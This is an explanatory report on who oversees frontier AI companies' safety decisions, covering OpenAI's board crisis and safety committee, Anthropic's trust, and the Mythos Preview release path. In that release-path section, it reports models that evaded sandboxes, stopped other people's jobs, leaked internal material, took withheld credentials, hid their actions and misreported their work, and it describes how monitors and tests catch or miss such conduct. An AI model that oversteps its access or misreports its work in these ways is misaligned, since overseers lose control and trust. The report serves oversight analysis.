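# Who should check a frontier AI company's safety decisions: internal staff, outside evaluators and junior challengers

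## Who decides that an AI model is safe enough, and who can check the decision

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general AI models. They have to make safety decisions about whether to train a model, use it internally, release it, restrict it or withdraw it, and how much risk to accept. Some of that risk falls on their customers, and some on people who have never dealt with them. Governments have begun to legislate, but companies still mostly make these decisions themselves, under rules they wrote.

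The rules usually take the form of a published safety policy. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the policies contained conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. But the person who judges whether a model has met such a condition normally works for the company that wants to sell the model.

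### One model's path from training to release

Anthropic made several separate safety decisions about Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026, before any customer had access to the model. Nearly everything outsiders know about these decisions comes from Anthropic's own account in its *System Card* (2026), the safety document it published with the model.

In the later part of training, called reinforcement learning, a model attempts a great many tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever behavior earned a good score. The model already runs code and uses tools at this stage. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts and found attempts to get around the training environment's network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes. In about 0.01% of episodes an attempt succeeded, which let the model download data and skip the work. Partly for this reason,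 Anthropic's risk assessment informs decisions about whether to continue training as well as whether to release the model.

Anthropic next had to decide whether to let staff use the model for real work. It had previously allowed this as soon as a version looked ready on tests run during training. This time, early signs of a large jump in ability worried the company, so for 24 hours it kept the model out of its internal coding tools and let only a small test group use it. Meanwhile, a team from alignment (the study of whether a model acts as its developers intend), interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and security ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. One replayed a week of real coding requests from staff. In another, security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The team found no evidence of coherent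 misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Research leadership reviewed the recommendation and lifted the block, and staff could use the model from 24 February.

The review missed the most serious behavior. Anthropic later observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all of them with early versions of the model. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation job, the model stopped every similar job on the server, including other people's, despite warnings to be careful. It posted internal technical material on a public web page against the user's wishes. In several cases it read computer memory to get login credentials that staff had deliberately withheld from it.

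Anthropic conceded that when it let staff use these versions, it had not known how much risk they posed. The worst behaviour was rare and appeared in long working sessions, which automated tests reproduce poorly. Testers also had only one day, which led them to focus on the most blatant failures. Limiting testing to a small group kept the model contained, but the group could not try it in as wide a variety of situations as the whole company soon did.

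The model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and Anthropic then decided to release it only to a limited set of partners that maintain important software, for defensive work. The company noted in a footnote that its safety policy did not require this restriction. In June, Anthropic released its next model of this class in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had extra safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, without the relevant safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners.

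An AI model can harm people outside the company before it is released. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that models it was testing internally had escaped their isolated environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI tools. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared this to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and landing on people who were not passengers. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* described a smaller case from September, in which a model still in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes.

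By then OpenAI was already pausing training on safety grounds. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next.

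Internal use also carries a slower danger that is harder to notice. Models now write much of the code that companies use to build and test the next models. Transformer reports Anthropic's own figure as over 80% in June 2026. In a risk report, a company argues how large the risks from its models are and why. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the risk report on Mythos Preview, works through cases such as a model that quietly underperforms on safety research, or one that plants flaws in code for a later model to exploit. Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than for its earlier models. A checker brought in only at release could come too late in either case.

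### The possible checkers

Many industries, including banking and aviation, use the "three lines" model to divide responsibility for managing risk. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how the model would apply to AI companies. The first line is the researchers and product managers who take risks by building the models. The second line oversees and supports them, and typically includes risk management, legal and compliance staff. The third line is internal audit, a unit that is on the company's payroll but independent of management. It gives the board its own assurance about whether the controls work. The board sits above all three lines, and outside auditors and evaluators are separate from them.

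The three lines of defense model is better treated as a description of roles than as a proven safeguard. It became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. A common complaint is that sharing responsibility among several people leaves no one really responsible.

A safety team does first-line work when it builds safeguards and second-line work when it judges whether they are good enough. Schuett observed that such teams rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management. Executives usually decide whether a model is safe enough, and they are also responsible for revenue and schedule. The board can replace the chief executive, but its non-executive directors work part-time and get most of their information from the executives they oversee. Internal auditors exist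 partly to solve that problem, by acting as the board's "eyes and ears". Schuett wrote that research labs the size of OpenAI at the time usually had no internal audit team, and argued that they should create one.

Outside evaluators are organisations not owned by the company that test its models or review its safety practices. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several of them, including government organisations, and used their results in its overall risk assessment.

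A government with the legal means can do more than test models. On 12 June 2026 a US export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had just released, as the software vendor Bike4Mind noted in its archive page, *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*. California's officials could do much less that summer. Under the state's Senate Bill 53, Transformer reported, the largest developers file regular reports on the risks of internal use with an emergency-services office, where a single adviser is responsible for reviewing them. The law gave the state no power to make a company act on a report, however alarming it was.

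Employees with no formal part in the decision are often close to the evidence. Anthropic staff who used Mythos Preview every day, for instance, noticed that even the final version tended to continue with a task when it should have waited for a person. Anthropic has channels through which staff can report breaches of its safety policy or ask informally about a possible one (Anthropic, 2026). A junior challenger is a lower-ranking employee who questions the judgement of senior staff, sometimes at their request. This differs from reporting a breach, and the difference matters because a company can badly misjudge a model without anyone breaking a rule.

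### What a checker may have or lack

Five properties determine how much any of these people or bodies can do. Expertise is the ability to understand the evidence and notice what is missing from it. Access is what the checker can see and use, including the model without its safeguards, the training transcripts, the incident logs and the staff. Independence means that the checker's income, career and standing do not depend on the people whose decision is being checked. The fourth property is the power to stop the decision after a bad finding, and the fifth is the freedom to publish, which means telling outsiders about the finding without the company's consent.

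No checker has all five in full, and gaining more of one often means losing some of another. Mythos Preview is a fairly clear example. Anthropic found the serious incidents through its own monitoring, which searched huge numbers of internal transcripts. Outside partners reported none from their small-scale pilot use. Clear cases of the model covering up what it had done appeared in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts, so the partners' small sample was very unlikely to include one.

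But the insiders who saw the most also had a stake in the answer. The leaders who lifted the block after 24 hours ran the research that the model was about to speed up. There is no sign that this swayed them, and Anthropic itself published the review's failure, but an outsider has no good way to tell whether they were swayed. Schuett collects similar worries from other industries. Second-line staff work close to the people seeking profit and can take on their appetite for risk. This is a form of capture, in which checkers gradually adopt the interests or outlook of those they check. Second-line staff may also not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Even internal auditors sometimes side with the management they are supposed to monitor.

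Outside evaluators are freer than internal staff, but Schuett lists three drawbacks: they may lack context, the company may not want to share sensitive research with them, and an audit typically captures a single moment. A company could share its secrets in confidence, but the evaluators would then lose some freedom to publish. Anthropic withheld passages from the public version of its risk report because they might help people misuse the model or were commercially sensitive. It showed these passages to an internal stress-testing team and its technical staff, and promised to show them to some outside reviewers and to ask all the reviewers whether the omissions were appropriate. This is a partial remedy, because the public can learn that a reviewer objects to an omission, if the reviewer is allowed to say so, but not what the company left out.

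Giving more testers access to a possibly dangerous model also adds risk, because each one is another way for it to do damage or leak. Anthropic kept the first test group small for this reason.

### Advice, veto and publication

Some checks only advise, and the decision-maker may set their advice aside. One example is OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a body of senior staff. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and recommends whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Under the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leadership's decisions. A check with a veto can stop the decision even if the leadership disagrees, as the export-control directive did. A check that can only publish its findings cannot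 stop a decision directly, so it relies on customers, journalists and legislators to react.

In practice, the weight of a safety review depends a good deal on what happens if nobody acts. Anthropic's 24-hour review was formally advice, but the model stayed blocked until research leadership lifted the block. The same advice would carry less weight in a company where a launch goes ahead unless someone objects. Teams well below the top of a company can also hold narrow vetoes. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. This power applies to work in progress rather than to releases.

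Outside evaluations also differ in how independently they are published. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on alignment evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, a safety lab, but it is OpenAI's document. An evaluator that publishes its own report is in a stronger position, because others can compare the report with the company's summary. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview described findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group that had assessed the model's welfare. The day after publishing the card, Anthropic corrected that description to match the latest version of Eleos's report.

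Using any form of check raises the question of authority, meaning who has the last word. Whoever has it formally may not have it in practice. A board may have the legal right to overrule an executive and still fail if staff and investors the company needs will not go along with it. A related question is stability, meaning whether the organisation and the check itself survive the check's use. For example, a safety team that blocks a profitable launch may lose its budget the following year.

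Caution can cause problems for a company even when nobody inside it objects. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's stricter security standards in 2026 caused significant costs and delays to its research. When the company released GPT-6 Astra in September, it went first to vetted organisations, and paying subscribers who had expected access complained. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised within hours for a "messy rollout", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. OpenAI's leaders chose these precautions themselves. When a checker imposes such precautions on leaders who disagree, the leaders have a reason to replace the checker, and often the power to do so.

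## OpenAI's board: the check that failed in 2023 and its replacement

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he was back in charge, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. The board had been OpenAI's main internal check, and the others relied on it, because only the directors could overrule or replace the people running the company.

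The board's power came from an unusual structure. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, but a pure nonprofit could not raise enough money to train large models. So in 2019, as Lawfare recounts, it set up a for-profit subsidiary with a cap on what investors could earn. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, which had a legal duty to uphold the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as a person across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that investors in a typical startup take board seats and use them to hire and fire senior managers. OpenAI's investors had no such control, and the independent directors held no shares in the company.

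### Five days in November

The board had six members. Altman ran the company with Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chairman, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

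On 17 November the board announced Altman's dismissal in *OpenAI announces leadership transition* (2023). The only reason it gave was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work, and it offered no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman in his absence, expecting him to stay on as president, but he resigned the same day.

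Fan and Nguyen cite reports from 18 November that the board already wanted Altman and Brockman back because investors and employees were pushing for their return. On 19 November the board instead appointed a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming service Twitch. On 20 November Microsoft, OpenAI's main commercial partner, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research lab there.

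That day nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter to the board. They threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated the two men and resigned, and wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. They told the directors they were not competent to oversee OpenAI, and rejected the argument that the company was moving too fast for safety. Murati's name came first on the letter, three days after the board had put her in charge. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed.

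Late on 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return. The new board had three members: former Twitter chairman Bret Taylor, former US treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors behind the dismissal to keep his seat. Altman and Brockman did not get seats at first. Altman and Taylor told staff that OpenAI had lost no employees or customers and that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board.

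### What the dispute was about

According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the only outside review of Altman's dismissal found that it arose from a breakdown of trust between him and the board. The new board had hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents. The summary attributed none of the the dismissal to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. The review therefore did not support the common account of a fight between a safety-minded board and a commercial chief executive.

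WilmerHale found that the directors had accurately described their reasons for firing Altman, had acted within their broad discretion, and had not expected to destabilise the company. But it also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board then declared its full confidence in him and gave him back his board seat.

The review is weaker as evidence because OpenAI released only a summary of the findings (OODAloop, 2024), which outsiders cannot compare with the full report. The committee that oversaw the lawyers consisted of Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. They had no part in the original dispute, but they had strong reasons to want it settled.

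The directors gave more of their account in spring 2026, when Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, took the company to court for allegedly abandoning its nonprofit mission. Toner and McCauley both testified about the dismissal, Click2Houston (2026) reported. Former directors and executives described what they saw as Altman's resistance to the board's oversight and his dishonesty with senior colleagues, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. In recorded testimony, Murati said Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" and had at times deceived her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman attributed the conflict to misunderstandings and told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board." The jury sided with OpenAI in less than two hours, according to KTVU's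 *Live updates* (2026), but it was deciding Musk's claims, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman had been candid with his directors.

The two accounts differ more on what counts as a safety concern than on the facts. Taylor and Summers publicly rejected Toner and McCauley's version of events, and it seems fair to accept the review's finding that no particular model or launch led to the dismissal. But a part-time board can judge a safety decision only if the chief executive tells it the truth about the model and the testing. Directors who no longer believe him can't oversee safety or anything else, even if no dangerous product is involved.

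November 2023 tested whether OpenAI's board could use its strongest power, firing the CEO it was supposed to oversee. Nobody tried to block a dangerous release, so the episode is not evidence of whether a board could do that.

### Why a lawful power did not work

The directors' first problem was that, by their account, Altman controlled what they knew and had used that control badly. To get around him they needed other insiders, who would have to keep working at OpenAI afterwards. By the Monday, both Sutskever and Murati had signed a demand for Altman's return. Whatever either had seen of his conduct, neither was making the board's case to the staff.

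The board did not make the case for removing Altman either. Employees had to weigh a leader they knew against a single sentence about his candour. WilmerHale found that the board had acted on a shortened timetable, without giving key stakeholders notice, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a guide to the people involved from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that even Shear, the board's own choice to replace Altman, threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence. It also says Murati championed Altman's reinstatement while she was standing in for him.

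The directors had some reason to act quickly. Advance notice would have given Altman time to rally the staff and investors who rallied to him anyway, and a board that suspects its chief executive of misleading it has little reason to expect a fair inquiry while he is still in charge. But surprise helped the directors only until the announcement, after which they needed people to accept the decision and had prepared nothing to persuade them.

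Employees also had a financial reason to sign the letter. The independent directors held no shares, which kept them free of commercial pressure but also meant that they were risking other people's wealth. It is hard to establish how much wealth was involved in 2023, but in May 2026 the senior employee Joshua Achiam testified that his own stake was worth more than $10 million (The American Bazaar, 2026). The signatories did not appeal to money in the letter, and many may well have meant what they wrote about competence and the mission. But because their financial interests favored the same outcome, readers cannot tell from the letter which of the two motivated them.

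Microsoft's offer probably decided the matter, because it made the staff's threat to leave credible. Without it, they could have protested, but few would have resigned with nowhere to go. Employees who left would give up their shares, but those shares would be worth very little if everyone else left, so each new signature made it easier for the next person to sign. The directors could have held out and kept full legal control of OpenAI, but the company would have been nearly empty, while Altman and most of its researchers carried on inside Microsoft, where nobody had to follow the nonprofit's mission. A board that cared only about safety might have thought that worse than giving in.

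The investors had no board seats and could not outvote the directors, but OpenAI depended on Microsoft's computing power, and OpenAI's researchers could work elsewhere. Keeping investors off the board therefore protected the nonprofit much less than the structure suggested.

### Safety oversight after the old board

For most of the next year, OpenAI had no board safety committee independent of its chief executive. In March 2024, Altman rejoined the board, which also added three directors, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and created an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

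In May 2024 OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team, which it had created less than a year earlier to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The team's two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just left. Leike said publicly that safety had been losing out to products. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the company moved the remaining members into other research groups.

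The team did research and did not review launches, so ending it removed no veto. OpenAI did lose expertise and two senior people who could raise objections at the top of the company, one of whom had been a director six months earlier. No public evidence shows that the old board would have kept the team together, and companies do merge research groups for ordinary reasons. But Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified at the 2026 trial that the mission would be difficult to achieve without that kind of work, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

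Less than ten days after the break-up, OpenAI announced a new Safety and Security Committee (Fortune, 2024). Its job was to make recommendations to the full board, and four directors led it: Taylor, D'Angelo, the former Sony executive Nicole Seligman, and Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Several staff members, including the new chief scientist and the head of security, joined them. At this stage the committee could only advise, and Altman, the chief executive, was helping to advise on the safety of his own decisions.

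That arrangement lasted until September 2024, when OpenAI turned the body into an independent oversight committee of the board under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University (OpenAI, *An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Altman left the committee (Morris, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, 2024). It is now OpenAI's closest equivalent to the check it lost in 2023.

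Senior safety staff have continued to leave OpenAI. In July 2026 the company announced that one of its top safety and policy executives would leave, in a series of departures as it prepared to go public (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*). OpenAI also dismissed three researchers that year, a case discussed later.

### How OpenAI decides on a release now

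Safety decisions start well below the board. Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, staff run automated tests on any model that might plausibly reach one of the policy's "High" or "Critical" danger thresholds. A model at the High level would make existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and one at the Critical level would open up new routes. Staff report on the model's abilities to the Safety Advisory Group, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study. A second report covers the safeguards. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones.

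The group's recommendations do not bind OpenAI's leadership, which the policy defines as the chief executive or a person he designates. That person may accept whatever risk remains and can decide without the group taking part, since the group cannot "filibuster". The leadership appoints the members and their chair, and members serve one-year terms, so it could remove a member it found troublesome by not reappointing them.

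Any employee, even one outside the group, may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material. An employee who suspects that the leadership dismissed a warning therefore has a chance of finding out whether it did.

The board sits above OpenAI's leadership and can reverse its decisions. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review those decisions and demand reports. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, refers to the same rules on who decides and adds that OpenAI will present material changes in that document to the committee. In November 2026, Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* still described this arrangement, in which Altman or his delegate has the final say on a release unless the committee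 steps in.

### The attorneys general's conditions

Until 2025, the committee's powers came entirely from OpenAI's own board, which could have altered them at will. That changed after OpenAI proposed, at the end of 2024, to free its business from the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities, so OpenAI could not safely go ahead without satisfying both. After about a year of review, they agreed not to object to a revised plan. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, which runs the business. OpenAI Group is a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose in its charter.

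The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI on 27 October places the committee in the Foundation, outside the business's direct control. The committee may require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that OpenAI announces the change, judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully and stays more protective than the rival. The committee can still block a release that the relaxed rules would permit.

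Several other terms deal with weaknesses that the 2023 board had:

- On safety and security, the directors of OpenAI Group must consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of OpenAI Group, but may attend all its board and committee meetings and receives everything its directors receive on safety.
- The Foundation can call on the company's models, research and employees where its mission reasonably requires them. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.
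- OpenAI must tell California's attorney general in advance of any material change to the committee's authority.

Delaware secured largely the same commitments. In the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general described her legal role as representing the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity". That role already existed when the staff revolted in 2023, but the specific written commitments are new, and a public official can go to court if OpenAI breaks them.

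In an interview in The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed the authority his committee already had. They added protection for the committee, because OpenAI can no longer weaken it quietly. They protect Kolter's own position less, since the California memorandum names him as chair at the time of the restructuring but gives him no fixed term.

The documents also leave unclear whether a launch needs the committee's consent. California's memorandum gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, which suggests that a launch must wait for its approval. The Preparedness Framework describes a committee that has "visibility" and can review the leadership's decisions, which suggests that a launch goes ahead unless the committee objects. The second arrangement is much weaker, because part-time directors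 would have to notice the problem themselves. The details were in a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI had not published when the restructuring went through.

The committee's explicit power to halt covers only releases. The committee also oversees safety practices in model development, and its approval right may well extend to them, but neither attorney general spelled out a power to stop a training run or the internal use of a model. The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing, when there was no release to halt.

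### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them. When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board, so the power to dismiss that board lay mostly with its own members.

The most careful criticism of this setup is *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition whose leaders include a former OpenAI employee. The coalition called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan, and the committee's approval right the most important gain. But it doubted that even conscientious directors could keep track of which board they were serving at a given moment. It also argued that the Foundation's right to hire and fire would be effectively meaningless if most directors were loyal first to the business. The attorneys general's remedy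 is annual training on the directors' separate duties, which seems modest for a conflict of this size.

The coalition found other weaknesses. Shareholders of OpenAI Group can also dismiss its directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months, and might use this power against directors they think take the mission too seriously. The Foundation owns about 26% of the company and will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, so it has its own financial reason to prefer speed. A few part-time directors cannot realistically oversee thousands of employees developing a fast-moving frontier technology. The coalition wanted the committee to have full-time staff and outside experts to make it "more than a rubber stamp".

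Robert Weissman, another critic, went further, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", since he saw no sign that it had ever made the business follow its values. The nonprofit's board did try to impose its will on the management in 2023, but it lost, so the episode is weak evidence against his claim. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, views the settlement more favourably. She told Stokel-Walker that it offers stronger protection than the earlier proposals, though with directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

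The new check may be easier to use than the old one. The 2023 board's main power was to dismiss the chief executive, and using it put everybody's job and shares in doubt at once. A committee that delayed one model for six weeks would give staff much less reason to revolt, and it could justify the delay with test results that employees are entitled to see in summary. It would also be using a power that OpenAI has acknowledged in writing to two states. Fan and Nguyen propose a law requiring AI startups to have a board-level safety committee.

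However, the committee would face many of the same problems as the old board if OpenAI's leadership were determined to resist it. Researchers can still leave for competitors. Their shares are worth far more than in 2023, and a delay close to a public share sale could be very expensive.

### The case for and against Paul Christiano

Delaware and California both required the Foundation to have, within a year, a second director who was not on the company's board. On 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, OpenAI announced that Paul Christiano would join the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards. But according to the OpenAI Foundation's own announcement, he will be only a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group, which is what Delaware's condition calls for. California's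 memorandum refers to a "current" director, which, read literally, might mean someone already serving in October 2025.

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and worked on testing frontier models for the US government. The committee had four members in November 2025, including a retired general who had led US Cyber Command. Its critics had asked for technical expertise like Christiano's.

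He has also been willing to criticise the company. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*, he has warned that AI could soon create a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control, and that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Having said so publicly, he will find it awkward to approve releases without asking hard questions. The Foundation gave his willingness to criticise as a reason for choosing him, and wrote that its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

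The objections concern Christiano's independence and the government's. He is a former OpenAI employee and remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models. Other officials had already moved to AI companies, and Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported criticism that the companies were hiring them to influence regulation. Christiano has agreed to recuse himself at the Center from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This addresses the most obvious conflict, but it also takes one of the Center's leading experts off outside testing so that he can help check one company from inside.

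On balance, the appointment probably strengthens the committee. Its earlier critics worried most about divided loyalties and limited expertise, and the new member helps with both. But he is only one part-time member, and most of his fellow directors at the Foundation also sit on the company's board.

### Whether the committee has ever stopped a release

No public record shows that the committee has ever halted a release or required changes to one. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025 whether it had, he declined to answer because the committee's proceedings are confidential. He said it can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met".

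The closest thing to a public case came in September 2026, when OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its instructions and for telling users accurately what work it had done. It was more persistent than earlier models when a task became difficult, and that persistence had to be weighed against unauthorised behaviour. Management announced the delay, and neither Beaumont nor CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* mentioned the committee.

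Management may have acted before the committee needed to, which is how a credible veto should usually work. The committee may have insisted in private, or played no part at all. While its proceedings stay confidential, customers and legislators cannot distinguish a committee that management takes seriously from one that has never objected to anything.

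## Anthropic's trust: outsiders who appoint the directors

Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written most of OpenAI's charter. In November 2023, while OpenAI's board was losing its fight with Altman, investors and clients kept asking Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect the company's mission from commercial pressure, helps choose the directors who oversee the chief executive but has no direct power over him.

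For three years, outsiders had only a few company statements from which to work out how the trust operated. Anthropic gave far more detail in its share offering prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, a little over three weeks before its shares began trading. The prospectus shows that the trust is weaker than most earlier accounts suggested.

### The trustees

The trust is meant to have five members, with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported. Anthropic has also announced the appointments of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's safety committee, was an early trustee, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has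 An Opportunity*.

Sitting trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. The company's original description of the trust, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, gave trustees one-year terms. That is short for people who have to learn how a frontier AI company works, but the other trustees decide whether someone stays. So management can't quietly drop a troublesome trustee the way OpenAI's leadership can drop a member of its Safety Advisory Group.

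The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they would lose no money if a decision caused a costly delay. They vote as a unit through a single "Class T" share, which pays them nothing and which they cannot sell. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, owns about a quarter of the business it controls, so a costly delay would hurt it financially.

The trustees' independence from the founders is harder to judge, because the founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Those doubts should fade as the membership turns over, though the company still has a say in each new appointment.

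### Seven seats on the board

In late 2023 the trust elected one of Anthropic's five directors, and the company expected that to rise to three of five. The board now has seven seats. According to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the prospectus lets the trust elect three directors on its own and nominate a fourth. The fourth cannot join or leave the board without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. The usual summary, that the trust can appoint and remove four directors, omits this condition.

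Shareholders elect the other three directors, but the founders can always win the vote. They hold a single "Class F" share through a company named Founder LLC, and it carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder still at the company has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and the majority decides. Amodei therefore needs three of his six co-founders to agree with him.

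The trust and the founders each control three seats and must agree on the seventh, so neither can appoint a majority without the other's consent. If the other six directors split evenly, the deciding vote would go to someone both sides had accepted and neither could remove alone.

The founders got their hold on the seventh seat through an exemption that Anthropic has because of the trust's power over the board. That power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under the rules of the Nasdaq stock exchange, KSL reported, and controlled companies do not need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee, where she can help to block the trust's fourth director.

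The founders' control ends about three years after fewer than three of them remain at the company, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The trust would then have the most influence on the board. But the newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects this to happen well after the date by which Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world. If that is right, the trust will be at its weakest during the years when the most dangerous decisions come up.

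### What the directors owe, and to whom

All seven directors have the same legal duties, whoever elected them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, like OpenAI Group. Its board must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the purpose in its charter, which is to build advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's long-term good.

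Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used the sale of Twitter to explain the difference to La Nación. Elon Musk offered so much more than the company was worth that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed their doubts about him against the price. Anthropic's directors are likewise allowed to give up revenue from a model they consider dangerous. The company warns investors in its prospectus that it might delay or abandon opportunities for such reasons, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* noted.

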